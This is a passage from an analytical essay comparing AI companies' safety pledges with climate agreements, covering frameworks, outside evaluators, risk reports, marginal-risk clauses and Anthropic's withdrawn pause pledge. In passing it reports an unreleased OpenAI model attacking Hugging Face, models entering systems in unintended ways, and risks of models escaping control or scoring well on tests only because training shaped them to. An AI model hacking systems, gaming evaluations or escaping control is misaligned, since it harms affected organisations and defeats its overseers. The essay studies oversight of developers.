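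It is therefore impossible to tell whether OpenAI kept its pledge, even though it published more about this decision than companies usually do. It clearly made some sacrifice by holding back, and it did so without waiting for its rivals. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to slow down, because one of its models had just attacked another company and it needed to secure its systems anyway. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored concerns its staff raised about model security months before the attack.

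OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dated back to 2023, and models were now approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it described. The slowdown delayed the model, but by October the public was using it as GPT-6 Astra, and AFP reported that an engineer had used it to solve a Napoleonic cipher.

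Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models in November 2026, so both it and OpenAI have now held back after weakening their pledges to do so. Judging by the pledges alone, neither would have seemed likely to. A company's written terms are evidently a poor guide to what it will do in a particular month. A weaker pledge may still make restraint less likely the next time, particularly if the danger is less embarrassing or a rival is closer.

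### Two joint pledges that are too recent to grade

The White House accord of September 2026, which Duball calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is about two months old. It has four layers of internal and external checks but no announced enforcement mechanism. Neither Mascellino's report nor Duball's mentions a deadline for the companies to put the checks in place, and without one it will be hard to call any company late.

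The companies could still clearly breach one part of the accord, in which they agreed that they should ensure their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Three of the six signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had recently disclosed incidents of roughly this kind. Another incident would be evidence against a company, but outsiders mostly learn of such incidents when the company reports them. A strict reading could therefore give the worst record to a signatory that looked hard for incidents and disclosed them all.

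On 9 November 2026 governments and companies signed another declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains two outright promises by developers. They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and they will build mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements. They also commit to "working on" their internal governance, so that it is clear who is responsible for what, the work has enough resources and someone independent oversees it, but the text sets no date for finishing this. They "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, but this wording doesn't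 commit them to any action.

Two published versions of the 2026 Paris declaration on AI safety differ in their signatories and priorities. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI, and adds "verification" to the list of urgent priorities. The declaration was open to new signatories, so some of these changes are ordinary updates, but anyone who later assesses whether the pledges were kept will have to choose a version.

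*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration, while Google and Meta had not signed by the following day. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. The signatories set no common limit on risk, so two companies could both honour the text even if one released a much more dangerous model than the other.

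A fair test in a year or two would be whether the signatories have created the shared public collection of evaluation results they agreed to, and whether it contains anything a company would have preferred to keep private.

### The record so far

The costs in this table are rough judgements, because no company publishes what its promises cost.

| Pledge | Cost of keeping it | Design features | Outcome |
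|---|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights (White House, 2023) | High | No deadline, no monitoring, little disclosure | Impossible to tell for most companies |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | Low | Fixed deadline, public result | 12 of 20 published, at least one of them late; 8 in breach at the end of 2025 |
| Never develop or deploy a model above its risk threshold (Seoul, 2024) | Potentially very high | Company sets the threshold and judges the risk | Impossible to tell |
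| Report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Low | Public result, unclear which releases count | Kept late |
| 20 per cent of 2023 computing power for alignment (OpenAI) | High | Precise number, no reporting | Impossible to tell, probably breached in its first year |
| ASL-3 safeguards for dangerous models (Anthropic) | Moderate to high | If-then rule, company can revise it at any time | Narrowed, then kept |
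| Pause if safeguards fall behind (Anthropic, until February 2026) | Very high | If-then rule, company can revise it at any time | Withdrawn openly |
| Halt development at "Critical" (OpenAI) | Very high | If-then rule, company judges whether it applies | Impossible to tell, though a costly partial halt followed |
| Host embedded evaluators (Anthropic, 2026) | Moderate | Specific, visible to outsiders, independent of rivals | Kept so far |
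| White House accord and Paris Call (2026) | Unclear | No clear deadlines or common risk limits | Too recent |

Companies mostly kept the promises that outsiders could easily check, while the outcome of the hidden ones is usually unknown. But the easily checked promises were also mostly the less demanding ones. Publishing a framework takes a few months of staff time, while halting development could lose a company its lead. If companies simply keep undemanding promises and avoid demanding ones, the table would look much the same even if visibility had no effect. Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators is a useful exception because it is both visible and fairly demanding, but it is one promise by one company and only a few months old.

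Chance could also produce a pattern in so few cases. If companies kept half their promises regardless of design, three promises that share a feature would all be kept one time in eight. With five or six features to check, at least one such run would not be surprising. The cases are not independent either. OpenAI and Anthropic made five of the six single-company pledges, so a trait of either company, such as unusually talkative employees, could look like an effect of how it writes its promises.

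The single cases are also not a random sample. Google's late report became known because people complained, including parliamentarians who wrote an open letter, and a report published on time draws no such complaints. Some breaches are missing because nobody outside the company learned of them. The table can't be used to calculate how often AI developers keep their promises, because nobody knows how many kept promises went unnoticed or how many broken ones went undiscovered.

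## Whether outsiders can tell if a pledge is kept

Outsiders can check most of a country's carbon dioxide emissions from public records, but they need an AI developer's cooperation to check most of its safety work. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. One evaluator, METR, soon found that Anthropic's public risk report omitted doubts that appeared in the private version. The companies still choose the evaluators and can remove evidence from their reports. Disclosure alone has been a poor guide to whether a company will keep its pledges.

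### What it takes to catch a broken promise

Outsiders can hold a party to its promise only if five conditions are met. The promise must be precise enough that a breach would be clear, and someone must be able to measure the conduct it covers. The party must publish the result, unless outsiders can work it out themselves. Someone independent must check the result, and an audience whose opinion matters to the party must react.

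Outsiders catch and respond to a breach only when all five conditions hold. If each condition holds four times in five, independently of the others, outsiders catch and respond to about one breach in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In the earlier two-party example, only a penalty of more than 3 would then deter a party that gains 1 by dropping out. If the audience reacts to only one breach in ten, even perfect measurement and auditing cannot raise the overall rate above one in ten.

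### How far climate reporting meets these conditions

Governments calculate their emissions by standard methods, and an outsider can repeat the main calculation for carbon dioxide. Suppose a country mines 100 million tonnes of coal in a year, imports 20 million, exports 30 million and adds 5 million to its stockpiles. It has burned about 85 million tonnes, which at roughly 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal emits about 204 million tonnes. If the government reports only 160 million, it has to explain the other 44 million. To hide those emissions, it would also have to falsify its energy statistics, and its trading partners keep their own records of the coal they bought and sold.

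Checking emissions against sales records works less well for methane from rice fields or the carbon that forests absorb, because neither leaves such records. Some pledges are also hard to check even when the emissions figures are reliable. A government may promise to keep emissions 20 per cent below "business as usual", which is its own forecast. A forecast of 100 million tonnes sets a limit of 80 million, but if the government later raises the forecast to 110 million, the limit rises to 88 million.

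Under the Paris Agreement, most countries must report their emissions and progress toward their pledges every two years. Experts review each report, and other governments can then question the country in an open session. The experts may point out errors and gaps but may not judge whether the pledge was ambitious enough. These reviews can't happen unless governments file their reports, and fewer than half of the parties had filed their first by the deadline at the end of 2024.

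Since Paris has no penalties, it relies on criticism. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (2022), by the political scientists Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz, reports survey experiments on whether criticism works, using national samples of Americans. Reading that foreign countries had criticised the United States over its climate commitments increased respondents' support for complying. Criticism was more effective against a country that had partly kept its promise than against one that had done nothing, though such a partly compliant country could weaken the effect by defending itself. Allies' criticism was not significantly more effective than that of other countries, and Democrats responded to criticism more than Republicans did.

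These experiments measured shifts in opinion, which a government may ignore. Respondents also learned of the criticism during the experiments, whereas real voters have to hear about it first. Even so, criticism seems to have the least effect on the countries that have done the least.

### Precise and vague promises in AI

One company's policy can contain promises of both kinds. The following two come from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy.

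| | Precise promise | Vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic will do | Publish a risk report every three to six months | Strive not to weaken its safety goals simply because it cannot achieve them |
| Evidence that would settle it | The dates of two reports | The old and new goals, and the reasons for changing them |
| Who has that evidence | Everyone | Everyone has the goals, but only Anthropic knows its reasons |

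The first report is dated February 2026, and the second appeared on 14 August, close to the longest gap allowed. An outsider can check this in a minute. The vague promise is harder to check. Suppose Anthropic plans to finish a security project by December and then moves the date to March. The delay is consistent with the promise if its engineers have found a better design, but it may not be if they have merely fallen behind. The published goals would look the same in both cases, so an outsider would need internal messages or the testimony of someone who was there.

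Precise pledges have their own weakness, because a company could meet a publication deadline with a report that contains very little. It is therefore also worth measuring what a framework commits a company to, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* did for twelve developers. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored every framework on each one. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

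The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any of the twelve on each of the 65 criteria. The result was 54 per cent, three times the median. At least on paper, most developers could therefore promise much more without devising new practices.

Some of the lowest scores were on points an outsider would need to detect a breach. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it set thresholds using words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, so a company could keep its word whether or not it paused. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

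These scores rate companies' documents rather than their behaviour, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. The criteria are also demanding for a young industry, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. But the industry's youth is a better excuse for low scores than for vague wording, because a company doesn't need decades of experience to write "will" instead of "may consider".

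Measuring what a developer does is harder still. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, and that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on a company's tests only because training taught it to do well on those tests.

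What outsiders can detect also depends on when they test. Until recently they often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator.

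### How Anthropic's risk reports work

Anthropic's policy has required risk reports since February 2026. Each covers the dangers the company has considered, its models' test results and safeguards, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. After approving a report, the chief executive and the responsible officer share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors.

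The public gets a redacted version. Anthropic may remove material to comply with the law, to protect trade secrets, public safety or someone's privacy, or for other reasons. It promises to acknowledge each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and any of them could notice a misleading redaction.

An outside review is compulsory only when two conditions hold:

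- The report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automating AI research.
- The redactions are so extensive that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions.

The first condition is circular because, if Anthropic wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, the rule that would bring in an outsider to correct the mistake does not apply. The trust can partly remedy this by asking for a review at any time, but the commentator Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report.

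Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval. They must have relevant expertise, no financial stake in the company and no close personal relationships with its staff. They see a nearly complete report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. They may publish anything except confidential information.

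### What the embedded evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic has gone beyond these rules with METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a six-person METR team "employee-like access". The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the publication terms.

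A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the terms of its agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

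| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person | OpenAI |
| What the evaluator sees | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see | A few models, selected tests and records, for six weeks | Selected models, training data and records, for four months |
| What the company may have removed | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model design | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
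| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | No results about models used only inside OpenAI | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Can the evaluator say how the limits affected its work? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a serious gap, because the model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. Transluce will examine at least one internal model and give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will see only the findings about released models. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but harder to justify for evidence that the company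 broke a promise.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge but plausibly meets the White House accord. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found many safety researchers who agreed that it fell short. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, so it is too early to call the pledge broken. But outsiders could identify the shortfall within about two months because the promise was fairly specific and the evaluators were free to publish their terms.

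The evaluators' independence is also open to question. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and shares a research centre with some of their employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

Anthropic does not pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR's funding is therefore less of a concern than its limited authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its examiners, Anthropic could end METR's access, although doing so after a critical report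 would look bad.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, wrote to the company's oversight bodies about this. One of them had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warn that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. The three are parties to a dispute, and accounts of the dismissals differ. But if their former colleagues are afraid, an evaluator with every formal right in the table could still learn less.

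### What METR found in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a test of whether outside review finds what a company has missed. In it, the company reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise expect in two. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes *or expects* that rate and AI is plausibly a substantial cause.

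METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version. Anthropic's private estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 "seems plausible". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

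The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it decides which side of the threshold the company is on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but described it as plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

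METR then made its own estimate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. With a range that wide, measurement alone cannot show whether a company has passed a twofold speed-up, so outsiders also depend heavily on how frankly the company describes its doubts.

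Anthropic's own staff had written down the doubt, and METR made it public. Cotra (2026), who did not work on METR's assessment, reads it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a share-sale filing that same week, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones.

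METR's review came twelve weeks after the report it examined. If Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before, it made about as much progress while the public waited for the review as it previously would have made in 24 weeks.

The public also could not verify much of METR's assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers.

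Anthropic removed nothing from a smaller review two weeks earlier, although the older terms let it veto publication altogether. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the August report's section on misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Its reviewers had seen only the internal report, whereas the later team had seen extensive company data. An evaluator with deeper access learns more that a company wants to keep secret, so the public does not automatically learn more when evaluators get better access.

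Review can also change what a company publishes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that, for the February report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) issued an original review and an updated one, which described revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

### Who reacts to what evaluators publish

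A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, though she broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

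A confidential copy would let the committee check METR's reasoning without helping Anthropic's rivals, provided nobody leaked it. But so far, the committee's reaction has led to little more for Anthropic than an uncomfortable exchange of letters.

AI safety pledges still attract more attention than corporate climate targets did. The media overlooked nearly all the missed climate targets, but NPR reported criticism of OpenAI's evaluator programme within two days of its announcement. Some of this interest probably comes from the year's series of incidents with AI agents, and a missed pledge may go unnoticed in a year with fewer incidents.

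### Whether disclosure punishes candour

Critics of transparency can argue that it rewards companies for promising little and admitting nothing. For example, Anthropic's August report disclosed that the company had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company then revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A rival that never looked for such a gap would have had nothing to disclose. The corporate climate record supports this argument, since companies in countries with disclosure laws were *more* likely to stop reporting on their targets.

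Economists' standard reply is that readers can treat silence as bad news. Suppose three companies know that they have had 1, 3 and 8 safety failures. Readers who hear nothing assume the average, 4, for each. The company with 1 failure gains by publishing its figure. Readers then assume an average of 5.5 for the other two, so the company with 3 failures publishes as well, and everyone can work out that the silent company has the worst record.

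Outsiders can learn from a company's silence only if they notice it and know that the company has something to report, and neither is guaranteed. The media did not report on any of the emission targets that companies quietly dropped. A company can also avoid looking for failures and then truthfully say that it knows of none.

Wang and colleagues applied the same questions to every company when they assessed the White House commitments, which makes silence easier to notice. SaferAI's criteria make vague wording easier to notice, because a company earns few points for saying that it "may consider" a pause. Anthropic's framework contained plenty of specific promises for critics to test, and it still scored highest. Such scoring can therefore reward candour, but only if customers, staff or legislators take notice of the scores.

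### Whether disclosure predicts follow-through

On this evidence, outsiders can learn little from disclosure alone about whether a company will keep a demanding promise. Anthropic's framework scored highest of the twelve, but Anthropic later publicly withdrew its pause pledge. Canada left Kyoto even though its emissions were public throughout its time in the agreement. Only small electricity savings followed the American climate programme that merely recorded the cuts companies reported.

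Disclosure makes outsiders more likely to learn of a breach, and to learn of it sooner. As in the two-party example, faster detection makes restraint easier to sustain, as long as somebody responds. Anthropic's change of position on its research threshold is the most encouraging AI case. The change came five days after METR published its findings, but it was also made in a securities filing, where a misleading statement can bring legal liability. Both the findings and the filing rules gave Anthropic a reason to be frank, and the timing does not show which mattered more.

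## Promises that depend on what rivals do

Many climate and AI promises apply only if others act too. The European Union offered a deeper emissions cut on this basis and never had to make it. In February 2026, Anthropic made its most demanding safety measures depend on what its rivals do. A conditional promise is easier to make and keep than an unconditional one. But it is often hard to tell whether the condition has been met, and under some clauses one careless company can release all the others from their promises.

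### Three kinds of condition

A competitor-contingent commitment is a promise that applies, or that its maker may relax, depending on what rivals do. Such promises take three forms:

- "I will if you will": the party does little at first, and more once others do the same.
- "I will unless you do not": the party does its full share at first, and may do less if others fall short.
- "I will match the best of you": the party adopts the highest standard that any rival has reached.

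In the earlier two-party example, an unconditional promise by A to hold back gives B no reason to do the same, because B gets 1 by holding back and 2 by carrying on. If A will hold back only when B does, B gets 1 by holding back and 0 by carrying on, so B does better to hold back. The promise works only if B believes it, and B has some reason for doubt, because once B has held back, A would gain by carrying on.

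The promises "I will if you will" and "I will unless you do not" differ only when one party, A, cannot tell what the other, B, is doing. If A can tell, then under either promise it holds back when B does and carries on when B does not. If A cannot tell, an "if" promise lets it carry on until it has evidence of B's restraint, while an "unless" promise requires it to hold back until it has evidence of B's lapse. The difference matters a great deal in AI, where companies know little about their rivals' safeguards.

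A promise to match the strongest safeguards in the industry helps the company that adopts them first. If a company adopts a costly safeguard alone, its payoff falls from 0 to −1, but if its rival has promised to match it, its payoff rises from 0 to 1. However, companies that promise only to match one another can all keep that promise without adopting any safeguards.

### The European Union's offer of a 30 per cent cut

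In March 2007 the European Union's leaders promised to cut emissions to 20 per cent below the 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to raise the cut to 30 per cent if other developed countries committed to comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

The Union never decided that others had met this condition. The offer was meant to help at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, which ended with a list of national pledges and no binding treaty. Nobody had defined "comparable" or "adequately", so other countries could not know what they had to do to trigger the deeper cut. Some of the Union's own members also did not want to go beyond 20 per cent, and Poland in particular opposed it.

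The offer was probably also too small to persuade the United States, China or any other country to change its energy policies. An extra 10 per cent of the Union's 1990 emissions was about 0.56 billion tonnes a year, a little over 1 per cent of the world total at the time.

Cost is a weaker explanation for the European Union's decision to stay at 20 per cent. In 2010 the European Commission estimated that the recession had lowered the yearly cost of that target from €70 billion to €48 billion, and that the conditional target of 30 per cent would cost €81 billion. The deeper cut would therefore have cost €11 billion a year more than governments had first expected to pay for the shallower one. Although the Union had promised only the 20 per cent cut unconditionally, it reached the conditional target in 2020, when the emissions of its 27 remaining members were about 31 per cent below the 1990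 level. The pandemic contributed to this, since emissions in 2019 were only 24 per cent below that level.

### Climate pledges that depend on money

Many developing countries have split their Paris pledges into a part they will deliver alone and a part that depends on foreign support. In 2022, for example, Indonesia promised to keep its emissions 31.89 per cent below its own forecast for 2030, or up to 43.2 per cent below with international help.

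This kind of condition works differently from the European offer, because a payment directly changes what restraint is worth. Suppose A alone holds back in the two-party example, so A gets −1 and B gets 2. If B pays A 1.5, each ends up with 0.5, and both are better off than if neither had acted. But this works only if B pays, and when there are several donors, each would rather leave the payment to the others. Rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 but did not reach that total until 2022. Many pledges also do not specify how much support they require or what kind, so when the conditional part fails, donors and recipients can each blame the other.

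### The case for one common commitment

Shortly before the Paris conference, the physicist David MacKay and the economists Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft argued in *Nature* that separate national pledges were the wrong design. In "Price carbon — I will if you will" (2015), they proposed that countries negotiate a common commitment to a minimum price on carbon emissions, which each would accept if the others did.

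A small change to the two-party example shows why this could work. Suppose each party chooses how many units of restraint to offer, and each unit takes 3 points from that party and gives each party 2. With separate pledges, a party loses a net 1 point on every unit it adds. If instead both must match the lower offer, then when A offers 5 units and B offers 3, both do 3. If B raises its offer to 4, both do 4, and B loses 3 more points but gains 4, 2 from its own extra unit and 2 from A's. A takes no risk by offering 5, because it will never have to do more than B.

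Some experimental evidence supports the idea. In a 2021 study by Schmidt and Ockenfels, players with different costs and benefits cooperated more when they negotiated one uniform commitment than when each negotiated their own. A set of commitments tailored to each player, which is closer to Kyoto's design, also did worse than the uniform commitment.

The obvious weakness is that the least willing country can hold down the price for everyone. If nine countries would accept €50 a tonne and the tenth insists on €5, everyone pays €5 unless the nine go ahead without it. A uniform price is also harder on poor countries, which is why MacKay and his co-authors wanted rich countries to compensate them. A government could introduce the agreed price and then quietly cut other fuel taxes to cancel it out. A reciprocal agreement still needs someone to check for cheating and respond to it.

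AI companies would face the further problem of having no common unit like a price per tonne. "Strong safeguards" at one company may differ greatly from those at another, so neither can easily tell whether it is matching the other.

### Clauses that let developers lower their safeguards

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer lower its safeguards when a rival's comparable model already has weaker ones. The argument is that if a terrorist can already get weapons advice from one company's model, a second company protects few people by refusing to give the same advice.

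*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), reports that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to marginal risk compared with competitors. Microsoft and Amazon did so only by implication, and the other four companies' provisions differed considerably.

| Company and date of text | What the company may change | Condition | Limits |
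|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | The safeguards it requires | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards it requires for that type of danger | OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed that a rival's dangerous model lacks comparable safeguards | The overall risk must not rise meaningfully, OpenAI must announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the rival |
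| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its recommended level of security | Its model is no more capable than public models with weaker security | None in the clause |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as critically dangerous at all | The threat would exist without this particular model | None in the definition |

These clauses spread quickly. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic replaced this with the much broader clause in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI published their own provisions within six months. Google DeepMind then softened its version by removing a line under which its adoption of the whole framework might depend on other organisations.

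OpenAI's clause has the most safeguards against abuse. Meta's approach is the hardest for outsiders to monitor, because the company does not have to announce that it is lowering anything. If a rival has already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta could conclude that its own model never reached the critical level. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies this test in practice.

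The wording may also have changed since then. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found weaker pause pledges at all four companies, and in August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework.

### Whether a second unsafe model adds little risk

A company that relies on such a clause must establish that the rival's model has the dangerous ability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little to the total risk. All three are hard to establish. Companies struggle to judge even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and they know less about a rival's, since competitors may exaggerate what their models can do and keep some safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure may also judge its own precautions more favourably than those of its rivals.

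The third judgement depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list conditions that would have to hold for the total risk to stay the same. Criminals would have to know about the rival's unsafe model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using two models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths.

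For accidents, the argument is weaker still. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, the number of victims depends on how many people use it, so a second unsafe chatbot hurts its own users whether or not the first exists. The same applies to loss of control over a model. If each unsafe model has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one of five escapes is almost 5 per cent.

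Even accurate judgements could lead to weaker safeguards. Suppose four developers' safeguards block 95 of every 100 dangerous requests and a fifth developer's block only 60. If each of the four only has to stay slightly more protective than the fifth, all four could drop to 61. OpenAI's separate condition about overall risk should prevent this, but only if the company applies it strictly. Safeguards could also weaken gradually, with each company making a small cut that looks harmless beside the cuts others have already made.

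Williams and colleagues cite no case of a company lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses. The danger is therefore inferred from how the clauses work, and companies may rarely use them.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its safety policy as a promise "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready. GovAI points out that a footnote contained the marginal-risk clause, so the pledge had always been conditional in principle.

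Before the rewrite, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors lacked similar ones. It now starts from less strict safeguards and promises stronger ones only if competitors have them or if it has a clear lead. For example, the old policy's plans for more capable models included protection from theft by state-sponsored hackers, which is now only a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic also stopped promising a written case that it had reduced the risks from models able to do an entry-level researcher's job. It kept its existing protections.

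Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the conditional promises, which cover three situations. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December 2026.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises | Whether it would delay its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as needed, while it believes its lead is significant |
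| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To meet or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does so |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

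The table leaves out the situation that worries people most, in which at least one capable competitor is close behind and cannot show that its models are safe. In that situation, Appendix A does not require Anthropic to delay anything. In April 2026 the company added that it might delay anyway, and in the current text it says it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Because this wording only describes an attitude, nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

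Anthropic also decides whether each situation applies, and concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure. It is unclear whether the promises about highly capable models have come into force. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic said in its November filing that it had met this threshold. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier the company wrote that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had done so, though it was uncertain. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. But Appendix A refers to models, so the filing alone does not settle whether the appendix's promises apply.

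The policy still allows an argument from marginal risk. Anthropic may go ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high, on the grounds that its own models add little. To do so, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The old clause did not require a comparison with competitors, so the new procedure is stricter in this respect.

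### The company's reasons and Karnofsky's defence

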